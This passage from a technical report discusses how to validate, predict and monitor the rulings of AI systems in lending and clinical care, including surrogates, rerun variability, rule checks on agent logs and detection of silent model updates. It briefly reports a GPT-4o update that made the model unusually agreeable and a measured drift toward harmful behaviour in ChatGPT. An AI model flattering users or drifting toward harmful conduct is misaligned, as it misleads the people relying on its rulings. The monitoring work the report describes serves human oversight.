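Ratings can be much less stable than choices. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 score 18 simulated counselling sessions three times each. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when most of the variation in scores comes from real differences between sessions rather than from reruns. The correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.96,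 depending on the model and the quality it was rating. A low value doesn't always indicate large changes between runs, because it can also occur when all the sessions get similar scores. All four models rated overall quality higher than a panel of 15 experts did, by 1.17 to 1.93 points on a five-point scale. High reliability did not ensure closer agreement with the panel, so a validator might predict some of these scores well even though experts would reject them.

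*ALLMTS* (2026) provides the most direct clinical estimate of the ceiling on fidelity. It tested a system that uses a language model to apply written triage guidelines, running 50 patient scenarios ten times each. On average, 97.4% of runs gave the most common ruling for their scenario. If new patients resembled those scenarios, no method could be expected to predict single rulings with a fidelity much above 97%. The system was right on all ten runs in 47 scenarios and varied between right and wrong in the other three. A version that searched the web instead of using the guidelines changed its ruling between runs in 13 of the 50 scenarios, making it less consistent than the language model with no documents.

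### When the inputs are text, documents and tools

The distance measure from the section on testing compares a new case with logged ones input by input, but a referral letter has no fixed list of inputs. The usual substitute is an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the validator can measure the distance between the lists.

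But two cases separated by a short distance can still get different rulings. "History of bleeding" and "no history of bleeding" differ by one word, and a drug system should treat them very differently. Wording with no medical significance can also change the ruling. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) varied patients' gender and the tone of the text in triage cases, and concluded that language models may react to these changes in ways that physicians do not. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which performance varied by up to 45% between prompts with the same meaning. It also cites a case where positive and negative phrasing led to contradictory answers based on the same retrieved evidence.

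A validator can measure the effect of wording by rewriting logged cases without changing the facts, but also needs to rerun cases with the wording unchanged as a baseline. If two wordings of the same file get different rulings 18% of the time, and two runs of a single wording disagree 11% of the time, rewording accounts for about seven percentage points. The paired tests in the previous section need the same correction when the system can rule differently on identical inputs, since some pairs would differ even if the changed input had no effect.

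Another approach is to extract a fixed set of facts from the text, such as income, debts and missed payments, and fit an ordinary surrogate to those. This can work fairly well, as it did with the three-input formula for GPT-4 Turbo's interest rates in the mortgage experiment. But the prompts in that experiment contained only a short list of facts, so a formula would probably do worse on real loan files full of letters and bank statements.

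Besides the text of the case, the model also receives the instructions in the prompt, any documents the system retrieves and the results of any tools it uses, such as a calculator or a credit-bureau lookup. Suppose the lender's model searches a policy manual and reads the three most relevant passages before each ruling. If staff add a passage on seasonal income, the search may return it in place of another, and a seasonal worker's application could get a different ruling from the same model. The log therefore has to include the full prompt, the retrieved passages and the tool results, as well as the model version and temperature. Even with this log, the validator has to either predict which passages the search will return for a new applicant or run the search before predicting the ruling.

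Deciding what counts as the same ruling is equally important. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that models repeated their own wording in only 11% to 26% of runs, although the average similarity in meaning between answers was 0.94 to 0.97. Larger models vary in content as well as phrasing. When GPT-5.4 answered one set of clinical questions three times, it made 536, 550 and 553 claims, according to *Verifiable by Construction* (2026). If the validator requires identical text, most reruns will look like new rulings. A similarity score is too lenient, because a letter that approves a loan may closely resemble one that refuses it. The better method is to extract the decision from each output and compare the decisions.

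An agent is a language model that takes actions through other software, so the decisions to predict are its actions. *Same Patient, Different Order* argues that earlier medical studies compared only single answers, such as a triage level or a summary. It instead examines the orders a clinical agent places, including what they contain and where they are sent. An agent might describe its plan in the same words twice but order different doses.

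### Forecasting reruns from a model's reasoning

Running every case ten times takes a lot of computation, so Levy and colleagues tried to get the same information from a single run. They studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They trained a second model, a forecaster, to read one run and predict the probability that another run would give the same answer, and how much each part of the input mattered.

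The researchers created the training data by running the target model ten times on each prompt, at a temperature of 0.6. If c of n valid runs gave a particular answer, the correct forecast for a run with that answer was

(c − 1)/(n − 1)

so if seven of ten runs answered "true", the figure for each of those seven was 6/9, or 0.67. For the second task, they removed one part of the prompt at a time, such as a piece of evidence, and ran the model ten more times. If the original answer appeared in a share f of runs before the removal and f′ after it, the importance of that part was

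(f − f′)/f

with negative values counted as zero. A fall from 90% to 36% gives an importance of 0.6. They used only prompts on which at least 70% of the original runs agreed, so that ordinary randomness would not swamp the effect of the removal.

Levy and colleagues built the forecaster from a copy of the target model, adding a component that outputs a number instead of text. They trained the whole copy on these figures. For comparison, they gave the same runs to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger models with no training on the target's behaviour, and asked for the same forecasts.

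The table gives the results for the main target, OLMo-3-7B-Think, as Spearman correlations. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Forecast and dataset | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer again: all | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| Factual claims (FEVEROUS) | 0.580 | 0.537 | 0.607 |
| Artificial logic puzzles (RuleTaker) | 0.627 | 0.245 | 0.069 |
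| Mathematical word problems (TreeCut) | 0.140 | 0.058 | −0.043 |
| Importance of input parts: all | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| Factual claims | 0.660 | 0.621 | 0.574 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.668 | 0.601 | 0.649 |
| Word problems | 0.840 | 0.804 | 0.775 |

The forecaster did better overall on both tasks and used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computation. Its advantage was larger with the second target, Qwen3.5-2B. For repeated answers, the forecaster's correlation was 0.740, compared with 0.224 for GPT-5.4 and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.6. For the importance of input parts, the figures were 0.653, 0.417 and 0.522, in the same order.

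With OLMo, however, the large gap in forecasting repeated answers came mostly from logic puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly ahead on factual claims, which require weighing written evidence and are probably the closest of the three tasks to reading a loan file. Even the trained forecaster was barely useful on word problems.

Results on new material were mixed. The researchers first trained a forecaster on non-numerical factual claims, then tested it on numerical ones. It beat both larger models, with correlations of 0.311 for repeated answers and 0.565 for the importance of input parts. In a harder test, they trained on two datasets and tested on the third, before and after brief further training on the third.

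| Dataset left out | Same answer again: before | After | Importance of input parts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.368 | 0.641 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.661 |
| Word problems | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.650 | 0.846 |

Without the extra training, the forecaster could not predict at all which answers to logic puzzles would recur. Similarly, a forecaster trained on a bank's consumer loans might fail on its business loans until the bank had also collected repeated runs on those.

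When Levy and colleagues removed the reasoning from the forecaster's input, the correlation fell from 0.568 to 0.316 for repeated answers, but only from 0.723 to 0.714 for the importance of input parts. They write that the removal hurt both tasks substantially, but their figures support this only for repeated answers. An institution whose log omits the reasoning might therefore still be able to forecast which parts of a file matter.

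The main reason for caution is that the targets had only about 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and none of the tasks was financial or medical. The best forecaster also started from the target's own parameters, which a vendor may not share. Training from random parameters instead reduced the correlations to 0.477 for repeated answers and 0.534 for the importance of input parts. Producing the training data also takes many runs. The 4,500 prompts for the first task needed 45,000 runs, and for the second, the 281 test prompts alone contained 16,320 removable parts, each of which needed its own set of runs.

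The forecaster also needs one run on the case, so it can't predict a ruling the system hasn't given yet. It would be most useful on the log, where it could flag rulings that another run might reverse. A rank correlation doesn't show whether the forecast probabilities are right, so the validator would still need some real reruns to calculate the ceiling.

### Assessor models

An assessor predicts how well a system will do on a case from its past test results. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, define it as a model of the form

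R̂(r | π, μ) ≈ Pr(R(π, μ) = r)

where π describes the system, μ describes the case, and R is the score that the system gets on it. If the score is simply right or wrong, the assessor gives the probability of a right answer. They used assessors as a baseline for predicting scores in multi-agent games, but the method applies to any system with test results for individual cases. They warn that the patterns an assessor learns depend on the mix of tasks in those results, which is the same weakness that a surrogate has.

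Assessors for language models often describe a case by the abilities it demands, such as knowledge or logical reasoning. More ability never hurts in these models. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, added behavioural tendencies, where both too much and too little can cause failure. Their example is a system that must choose the pot with more money but prefers red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. They write the chance of success as

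P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the ends of the range in which the system succeeds, a controls how sharply success falls off outside that range, and A scales the highest value to 1.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate test questions for four tendencies, including aversion to risk and willingness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They added these ratings to 18 ratings of the abilities each question demands, then trained assessors with and without the tendency ratings. For 12 models, they repeatedly trained assessors on five of six existing test collections and tested them on the sixth. Adding the tendency ratings raised the AUC by 0.019 on average and improved it for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.0068). When the training data included questions from all six collections, the gain was only 0.0015 and was not statistically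 significant (p = 0.38).

Tendencies therefore helped most on unfamiliar material, where a validator most needs help, but they didn't help much. On a separate set of 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, the average AUC stayed near 0.7 even with the tendencies. The same study shows that a tendency depends on both the model and its prompt. Instructions that encouraged or discouraged a tendency moved its measured level in the intended direction for most models, so a bank that rewrites its prompt would need to measure the tendencies again.

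Predicting whether a system will be correct is different from predicting its ruling. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% chance that a system will assign a new patient the right triage level out of five. If nobody yet knows the right level, the validator can't tell which one the system will assign. If the assessor instead predicts an error, knowing the right level still leaves four possibilities.

Two systems can also be equally accurate but make very different rulings. For example, a lender might have 100 borderline applicants, of whom 50 would repay and 50 would default. One system approves all 50 who would repay and 20 who would default. Another approves 30 who would repay and nobody who would default. Both are right 80% of the time, but the first approves 70 applicants and the second approves 30.

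A validator can still use the method by training a model to predict the system's rulings instead of whether they are correct. This model is a surrogate, and it uses the ratings as a fixed list of inputs, which text lacks. A rating for risk might well help predict loan refusals, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did not test this.

### Checking a log against stated rules

Some behaviour is easier to predict from a policy than from examples, if the system follows the policy. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) proposes a way to check from a log whether it does. The method suits agents that take many steps, because it can handle rules about the order of events, such as "no approval until someone has checked the applicant's income".

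1. The auditor writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The example becomes (not approved) until (income checked).
2. A labeller, which can be a language model, reads each step in the log and marks which of these events occurred.
3. A program rewrites the rule after each step so that it contains only what still has to hold. If the agent merely opens the file, the rule stays the same. If it checks the income, the rule becomes "true" and the log satisfies it. If it approves the loan first, the rule becomes "false" and the program reports a violation, along with the steps that led to it.

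The researchers prove that a reported violation is always real if every label is correct. This guarantee doesn't hold with imperfect labels, and small error rates compound. If a verdict depends on 50 labels, each 98% accurate with independent errors, the chance that all 50 are correct is 36%. The auditor also has to word rules carefully. "Every complaint must eventually get a reply" can never fail on a finite log, because the reply might still come, so the rule needs a deadline.

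Alamdari and colleagues tested the formal method on logs from language-model agents in a delivery-planning problem, a cooking game and a science simulation. They compared it with language models that read the whole log and judged it directly. The formal method identified violations more reliably, and even with a small model as labeller it outperformed the largest models used as judges. Labelling accuracy was 98% to 99% in the science simulation but 77% to 79% in the delivery problem. The comparison somewhat favours the formal method, since the researchers defined the right answers by running the same method with perfect labels.

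A separate experiment on artificial logs avoids that problem and supports the result. The researchers asked language models whether one event had eventually followed another. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell to near chance as the gap grew. The leading models handled this simple rule at gaps of up to 1,000 steps but became less accurate on a more complex one.

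If the log contains no violations, the binomial limit is an upper bound on how often the system could still break the rule in similar files. It does not predict which applicants the system will approve.

The method can also forecast violations while an agent is running. At each step, the program samples several continuations from the model and calculates the share that break a rule within the next three steps. If that share is above a threshold, the program intervenes, for example by reminding the agent of the rule or choosing the best of five new outputs. At least one type of intervention reduced violations for every combination of model and test setting, with little loss in task performance. The experiments measured how many violations remained but did not measure how often the forecasts were right.

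This kind of sampling requires live access to the model, so a log alone isn't enough. It also tends to miss rare events. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking a rule in the next three steps, ten sampled continuations will include no violation about 60% of the time.

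## Detecting that the log no longer describes the system

A surrogate describes the system as it was when it produced the log, so its predictions can go wrong if something has changed since. The cases may be different, staff or software may record the inputs differently, or the vendor may have changed the system. If refusals suddenly rise at the hypothetical lender, the validator needs to know which of these happened, because only a change to the system makes the old rulings out of date.

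### What each change breaks

When only the cases change, the system applies the same rule as before, but its accuracy can still fall. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination, which would greatly overestimate the risk of death once most people were vaccinated. If vaccination is not among the model's inputs, the same chart still gets the same score, so a surrogate would predict the inflated scores as well as it predicted the earlier ones.

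A surrogate's overall fidelity can also fall if the new mix contains more of the cases it predicts poorly. Suppose it is wrong on 1% of applicants with steady pay and 21% of those with irregular pay. When irregular earners make up 5% of applicants, the surrogate disagrees with the system on 2% of cases. When they make up 20%, it disagrees on 5%, although neither the system nor the surrogate has changed.

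A change in recording can reduce either accuracy or fidelity, depending on whether the system or only the surrogate receives the new values. Suppose a laboratory switches its glucose results from mg/dL to mmol/L, so that a reading of 180 becomes 10. A system that expects the old units will treat the patient as having dangerously low blood sugar. A surrogate that also receives the 10 may predict this mistake correctly, if the log contains enough very low readings. But if only the log switches units and the system still receives 180, the system's accuracy is unaffected and the surrogate mispredicts its rulings.

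When the system changes, the surrogate fails on every case where the ruling is now different. The system's own accuracy may well improve, since vendors often make changes for that reason.

### When the cases change

A model's outputs can change a lot when its patients change, as happened at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, with at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the model alerted on 9% of patients a day (953 of 10,159). Three weeks after, it alerted on 21% (1,363 of 6,634). Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

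The researchers say that cancelled operations and sicker patients can explain the higher share. Cancellations alone cannot explain it, because even if none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have covered only 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day need another explanation, such as sicker patients.

The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been right or wrong. The hospitals were presumably using version 1 of the model, which has fixed coefficients, so a surrogate that had recovered those coefficients could probably have predicted the extra alerts from the patients' charts without refitting. Someone who watched only the alert count might have concluded that Epic had changed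 the model.

Case-level data can separate these explanations. Let p(x) be the share of patients with recorded inputs x before the change and p′(x) the share after it, and let r(x) and r′(x) be the alert rates for those patients. The change in the overall alert rate is

Σ [p′(x) − p(x)] r(x) + Σ p′(x) [r′(x) − r(x)]

The left-hand sum measures the effect of the new mix of patients, and the right-hand sum measures the effect of different rulings for patients with the same recorded inputs. If nearly all of the change is in the left-hand sum, the rule has probably stayed the same. If much of it is in the right-hand sum, either the system has changed or an input missing from the log has shifted, as when the lender's website let in applicants with low cash reserves.

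A validator can often detect a change in the mix of cases before seeing any outcomes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, simulated such changes with the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital within two weeks. Then, without needing to know who died, they used a statistical test to check whether the network's outputs for two sets of patients came from the same distribution.

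Some of the shifts occurred where a validator might not expect them. At one hospital, the method found shifts when doctors changed how often they ordered two tests, BNP and D-dimer. For patients with respiratory disease, the network's AUC was 0.12 lower after these shifts. The method found no shift when two other hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which detects heart damage. The results also depended on the length of the comparison period. The researchers found no shift when they treated the pandemic as a single block, but a rolling 14-day window revealed one in April 2020.

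Subasri and colleagues also found that retraining the network in response to detected shifts kept it more accurate than leaving it unchanged. Their best settings updated it every 120 days. Retraining this often would make the network's outputs harder to predict, because the function a surrogate must approximate would change about three times a year. A hospital that retrains its system to keep it accurate may therefore make its log outdated sooner.

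### When the recording of inputs changes

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems at one Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds in that time, yet all four became less accurate. One estimated the risk that a patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. Its AUC fell from 0.82 before deployment to 0.78 after the first six months of use. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too cautious, fell from 1.01 to 0.71.

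Missing inputs were associated with worse calibration in every system, with standardised coefficients from −0.21 to −0.42. The coefficients for changes in patient demographics were only −0.03 to −0.06, and none was clearly different from zero. In the two systems with the largest increases in missing data, the gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had not finished.

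This is suggestive evidence from a single organisation. Each system supplied only about two dozen monthly observations, and two quantities that both drift over time can be correlated without one causing the other. Kopanitsa measured accuracy and did not measure how well a surrogate would have matched the systems.

The effect of late results on a surrogate depends on what the log stores. If the system replaces a missing result with a normal value and the log later fills in the true one, the surrogate is given a result that the system never had. If results are late for 4% of patients and the surrogate is wrong about 30% of those, late results cause disagreement on 1.2% of patients. If a backlog raises the share of late results to 20%, disagreement rises to 6%. Even if the log keeps the blank, the surrogate needs enough old cases with blanks to learn how the system handles them.

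Lending has a similar problem when software extracts an input from a document. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 11.1 Feb. Update* (2023) announced changes to the logic that finds rent payments in 12 months of bank data, so from February 2024 the same bank statements could give a different rent history. A surrogate that uses the extracted history could still work, but one fitted to the raw statements would have to learn the new logic.

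### Revisions of Desktop Underwriter

Desktop Underwriter is a useful example of a changing system because Fannie Mae publishes notes on each update. In September 2021, the system began to count regular rent payments in an applicant's favour. Fannie Mae's *Release Notes DU Version 11.0 Sept. Update* (2021) limited this to first-time buyers of a main home who had a credit score and had paid at least $300 a month in rent for at least a year. Their lender also had to supply 12 months of bank data.

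Notes like these show which of a surrogate's predictions are now in doubt. Rent history could only help an applicant, so it gave no reason to question predicted approvals, and it cast doubt on predicted refusals only for applicants who met all the conditions. The same update relaxed the minimum credit score of 620 for joint applicants by using the average of their scores instead of the lower one. A couple with scores of 619 and 693 had previously failed to meet the minimum, but now met it with an average of 656. The update also changed which income field the system read for some self-employed borrowers, which could change a ruling in either direction.

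Version 12.0, released in January 2025, stopped using variable income, such as bonuses and commission, as a risk factor and began to treat first-time buyers as lower risk, according to Fannie Mae's *Release Notes DU Version 12.0* (2024). It also changed the label on refusals of borrowers who applied too soon after a foreclosure or bankruptcy from "Refer with Caution" to "Approve/Ineligible". A surrogate that predicts the exact label would be wrong about all of these borrowers, but one that counts both labels as a denial, as the mortgage study by Bhutta and colleagues did, would still be right.

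Even a rule that is easy to learn from a log can later be removed. National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* reports that Fannie Mae removed the minimum credit score of 620 for applications created on or after 16 November 2025. A surrogate fitted to the earlier log would probably have reproduced that cut-off almost perfectly, and would keep predicting refusal for everyone below it.

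A system can change without a new version number. Fannie Mae's *Release Notes DU Version 12.1 June Update* (2026) announced a new risk assessment, new minimum credit standards and an expected "moderate reduction" in approvals, but the version number stayed at 12.1. The new standards applied only to applications created on or after 27 June, so two applications submitted on the same day in July could be subject to different standards. To tell them apart, the log must record the date the lender created each application as well as the date of the ruling.

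Different versions can also run side by side. When version 12.1 arrived in March 2026, applications that lenders had started under 12.0 stayed on 12.0, according to Fannie Mae's *Release Notes DU Version 12.1* (2026). Fannie Mae retired version 11.1 at the same time. Lenders can still read their old 11.1 results but can no longer submit to that version, so a validator studying how it worked has only the log.

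### Changes behind a language model's name

Companies that host language models publish less about their updates. In an early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same months, so a validator could not have assumed that updates would affect both models the same way.

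Newer models change too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that Kirgis and colleagues ran twice on ChatGPT-5, two months apart, using the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two runs.

OpenAI returns a code, called a system fingerprint, that is meant to identify the configuration behind an answer. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) analysed 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months and concluded that no name was stable enough to identify one configuration, including dated names, which are supposed to stay fixed. A new fingerprint might reflect only a change in servers or software that doesn't affect rulings, but the fingerprint is still worth storing in the log because the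 model's name alone cannot show which rulings came from the same configuration.

Even a brief change to a model can contaminate a log. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company withdrew it within four days. A lender that used GPT-4o to rule on 200 applications a week would have logged about 114 rulings from the altered model. Because the model's name stayed the same, the version field would not have distinguished those rulings from the rest.

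Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to notice such changes. They send the model a single letter, "x", and request one word fragment in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest fragments. These numbers vary slightly from one request to the next, so they repeat the request and average the results. For n fragments with averages āᵢ in one period and b̄ᵢ in another, the difference is

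S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

To check whether the statistic S is larger than chance would produce, the method shuffles the results between the two periods many times and recalculates S each time. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a test that asks 100 algebra questions.

The researchers then monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, they flagged nine likely changes across 14 models, a rate of 2.2 per model per year. At another, Chutes, the rate was 0.8. Only 23% of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return the probabilities the method needs. A validator also can't use the method to tell whether a change affects any rulings, and a change as small as one training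 step may affect very few.

A language model's ordinary randomness can easily look like an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the provider had silently changed something, but a single failure could equally be chance. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on the same 12 cases in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Chen and colleagues had found that the same version of a model gave different answers to 2.8% to 7.0% of repeated questions. At 7%, a chatbot would change about one of its 12 answers. Seven changes therefore look like more than chance, but these chatbots may have been less consistent than the models Chen and colleagues tested.

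### Three checks

A validator can monitor for all three kinds of change with the following routine.

1. For each new batch, compare the recorded inputs with those in the log, counting blanks as a separate category.
2. Record the surrogate's prediction for each new case before the ruling arrives, then count the disagreements, overall and for each important group.
3. After every update, and at regular intervals if the vendor doesn't announce updates, resubmit a fixed set of saved cases and compare the new rulings with the old ones.

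For the inputs, credit-risk staff often use the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ln(aᵢ/bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the share of logged cases in band i and aᵢ is the share of new ones. If irregular earners rise from 5% to 20% of applicants, the index is 0.15 × ln(0.20/0.05) − 0.15 × ln(0.80/0.95), or 0.23. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves attention and one above 0.25 is a large shift. The index examines one input at a time, so it can miss a new combination of familiar values. A classifier trained to tell logged cases from new ones, which the validator may already have built to calculate weights, can detect those.

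The checks give different results for each kind of change.

| What has changed | Recorded inputs | Disagreements on new cases | Replay of saved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cases | Shift, often in several inputs | May rise overall, but not within familiar groups | Same rulings |
| The recording of inputs | Sudden shift in one input, or more blanks | Rise where the system and the log hold different values, or where blanks were rare | Same rulings |
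| The system | No shift | Rise in the groups that the change affects | Different rulings |

The replay is the most informative check because it holds the inputs constant. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* applies this idea to medical chatbots and compares it with the control samples that hospital laboratories run to check their equipment. A replay of 300 randomly chosen cases has a 95% chance of revealing an update that changes 1% of rulings, by the same arithmetic as the binomial limit.

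Desktop Underwriter shows how a replay can miss a change. If a validator had resubmitted old applications after the June 2026 update, the system would have judged them all by the old credit standards, because the new ones applied only to applications created on or after 27 June. To test the new standards, the validator has to enter the saved data as new applications. Old cases may also lack an input that an update introduces. In September 2021, the system began looking for rent payments in applicants' bank data. Few earlier applications would have included that data, so replaying them would have shown little effect from the change. The validator should read the release notes and add made-up cases that contain the new input.

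At the rates Chen and colleagues found, replaying 300 cases through an unchanged language model would still change 8 to 21 rulings. The validator therefore needs several runs from before the update as a baseline.

### Setting an alarm

The hypothetical lender receives 200 applications a week, and its surrogate normally disagrees with the system on 2% of them, or four a week. The validator decides to investigate whenever a week has ten or more disagreements. If each case has an independent probability p of a disagreement, the chance of an alarm is

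Σⱼ₌₁₀²⁰⁰ C(200, j) pʲ (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ʲ

At a disagreement rate of p = 2%, the chance of a false alarm in any one week is 0.7%, so one should occur about every two and a half years. If a change raises the disagreement rate to 5%, the chance of an alarm is 54.5% in any one week, 79% within two weeks and 91% within three. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more changes.

| Disagreements needed for an alarm | Weekly chance of a false alarm (2% rate) | Weekly chance of detection (5% rate) |
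|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.9% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 54.5% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 30.0% |

These figures depend on the 2% baseline, which came from 20 errors in 1,000 test cases. If the true rate were 2.9%, the upper limit calculated earlier, the ten-case alarm would go off in about 7% of weeks without any change. The alarm also misses most small changes, since a rise from 2% to 3% would trigger it in only 8% of weeks. Combining four weeks of cases makes both small and large changes easier to detect, but slows the response. With an alarm at 27 or more disagreements in 800 cases, the chance of a false alarm is still under 1%, and the chance of detecting a rise to 5% is about 99%.

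An overall count is especially likely to miss a change that affects a small group. About four applicants a week are self-employed with short records. If the system reversed its rulings on all of them, the expected number of disagreements would rise from four to about eight, which is still below the threshold. A separate count for the group would reveal the change much sooner. If the surrogate is normally wrong on 2% of these applicants too, two or more disagreements among four would occur by chance in only about 0.2% of weeks. Each extra group adds false alarms, so it is best to choose a few groups in advance.

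Once the validator confirms that the system has changed, the old test results no longer support any limit on the surrogate's error rate for the rulings in question. At four self-employed applicants a week, the lender would need about 75 weeks to collect the 299 new error-free cases that would show an error rate below 1% for that group.

Vendors may change their systems sooner than that. Fannie Mae's *Release Notes DU Version 12.1 September Update* (2026) records updates to Desktop Underwriter in March, June and September 2026, and its *The mortgage industry's leading underwriting system* lists further changes for November and December. Not every update changes recommendations, but if a vendor did change them every three months, the lender would see only about 52 of these applicants between changes. Even if there were no errors among those 52, the upper limit on the group's error rate would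 be 5.6%. For small groups, querying the new version is the only practical way to collect enough cases before the next change.

### What supervisors expect

US guidance recommends that banks monitor their models but does not recommend predicting a model's outputs. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, describes ongoing monitoring as a check on whether a model performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. Banks should also do this monitoring, along with outcomes analysis, for models they buy from vendors. The guidance mentions comparing a model with other models as one way to assess its design. Those other models could include a surrogate, but the guidance leaves that choice to the bank.

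The guidance is not binding. Under the guidance, supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it, although they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own), so banks must rely on their own risk management to decide what controls those systems need. A lender whose language model changes without notice therefore gets no specific advice from the guidance.

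When the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve, it also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its principles cover how a bank should identify, govern, develop and validate its models and limit their risks. Like the US guidance, it mainly addresses whether models perform as intended and sets no standard for predicting individual outputs.

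The FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan for a medical device in the US. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to the software, how it will test and release them, and what benefits and risks it expects. It can then make those changes without a new application for each one. A hospital that could see the plan would know what kinds of update to expect and could prepare cases to replay after each one. The manufacturer has to show that the updated device is still safe and effective, but it doesn't have to show which patients will get a different result.

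Comparing outputs with outcomes can miss a change. Suppose an update makes a lender's system approve 50 applicants a month it would previously have refused, and refuse 50 it would have approved. If 3% of each group would default, the default rate stays the same, and the lender learns even this only months or years later. Replaying a month's applications through the updated system on the day of the update would show 100 changed rulings.
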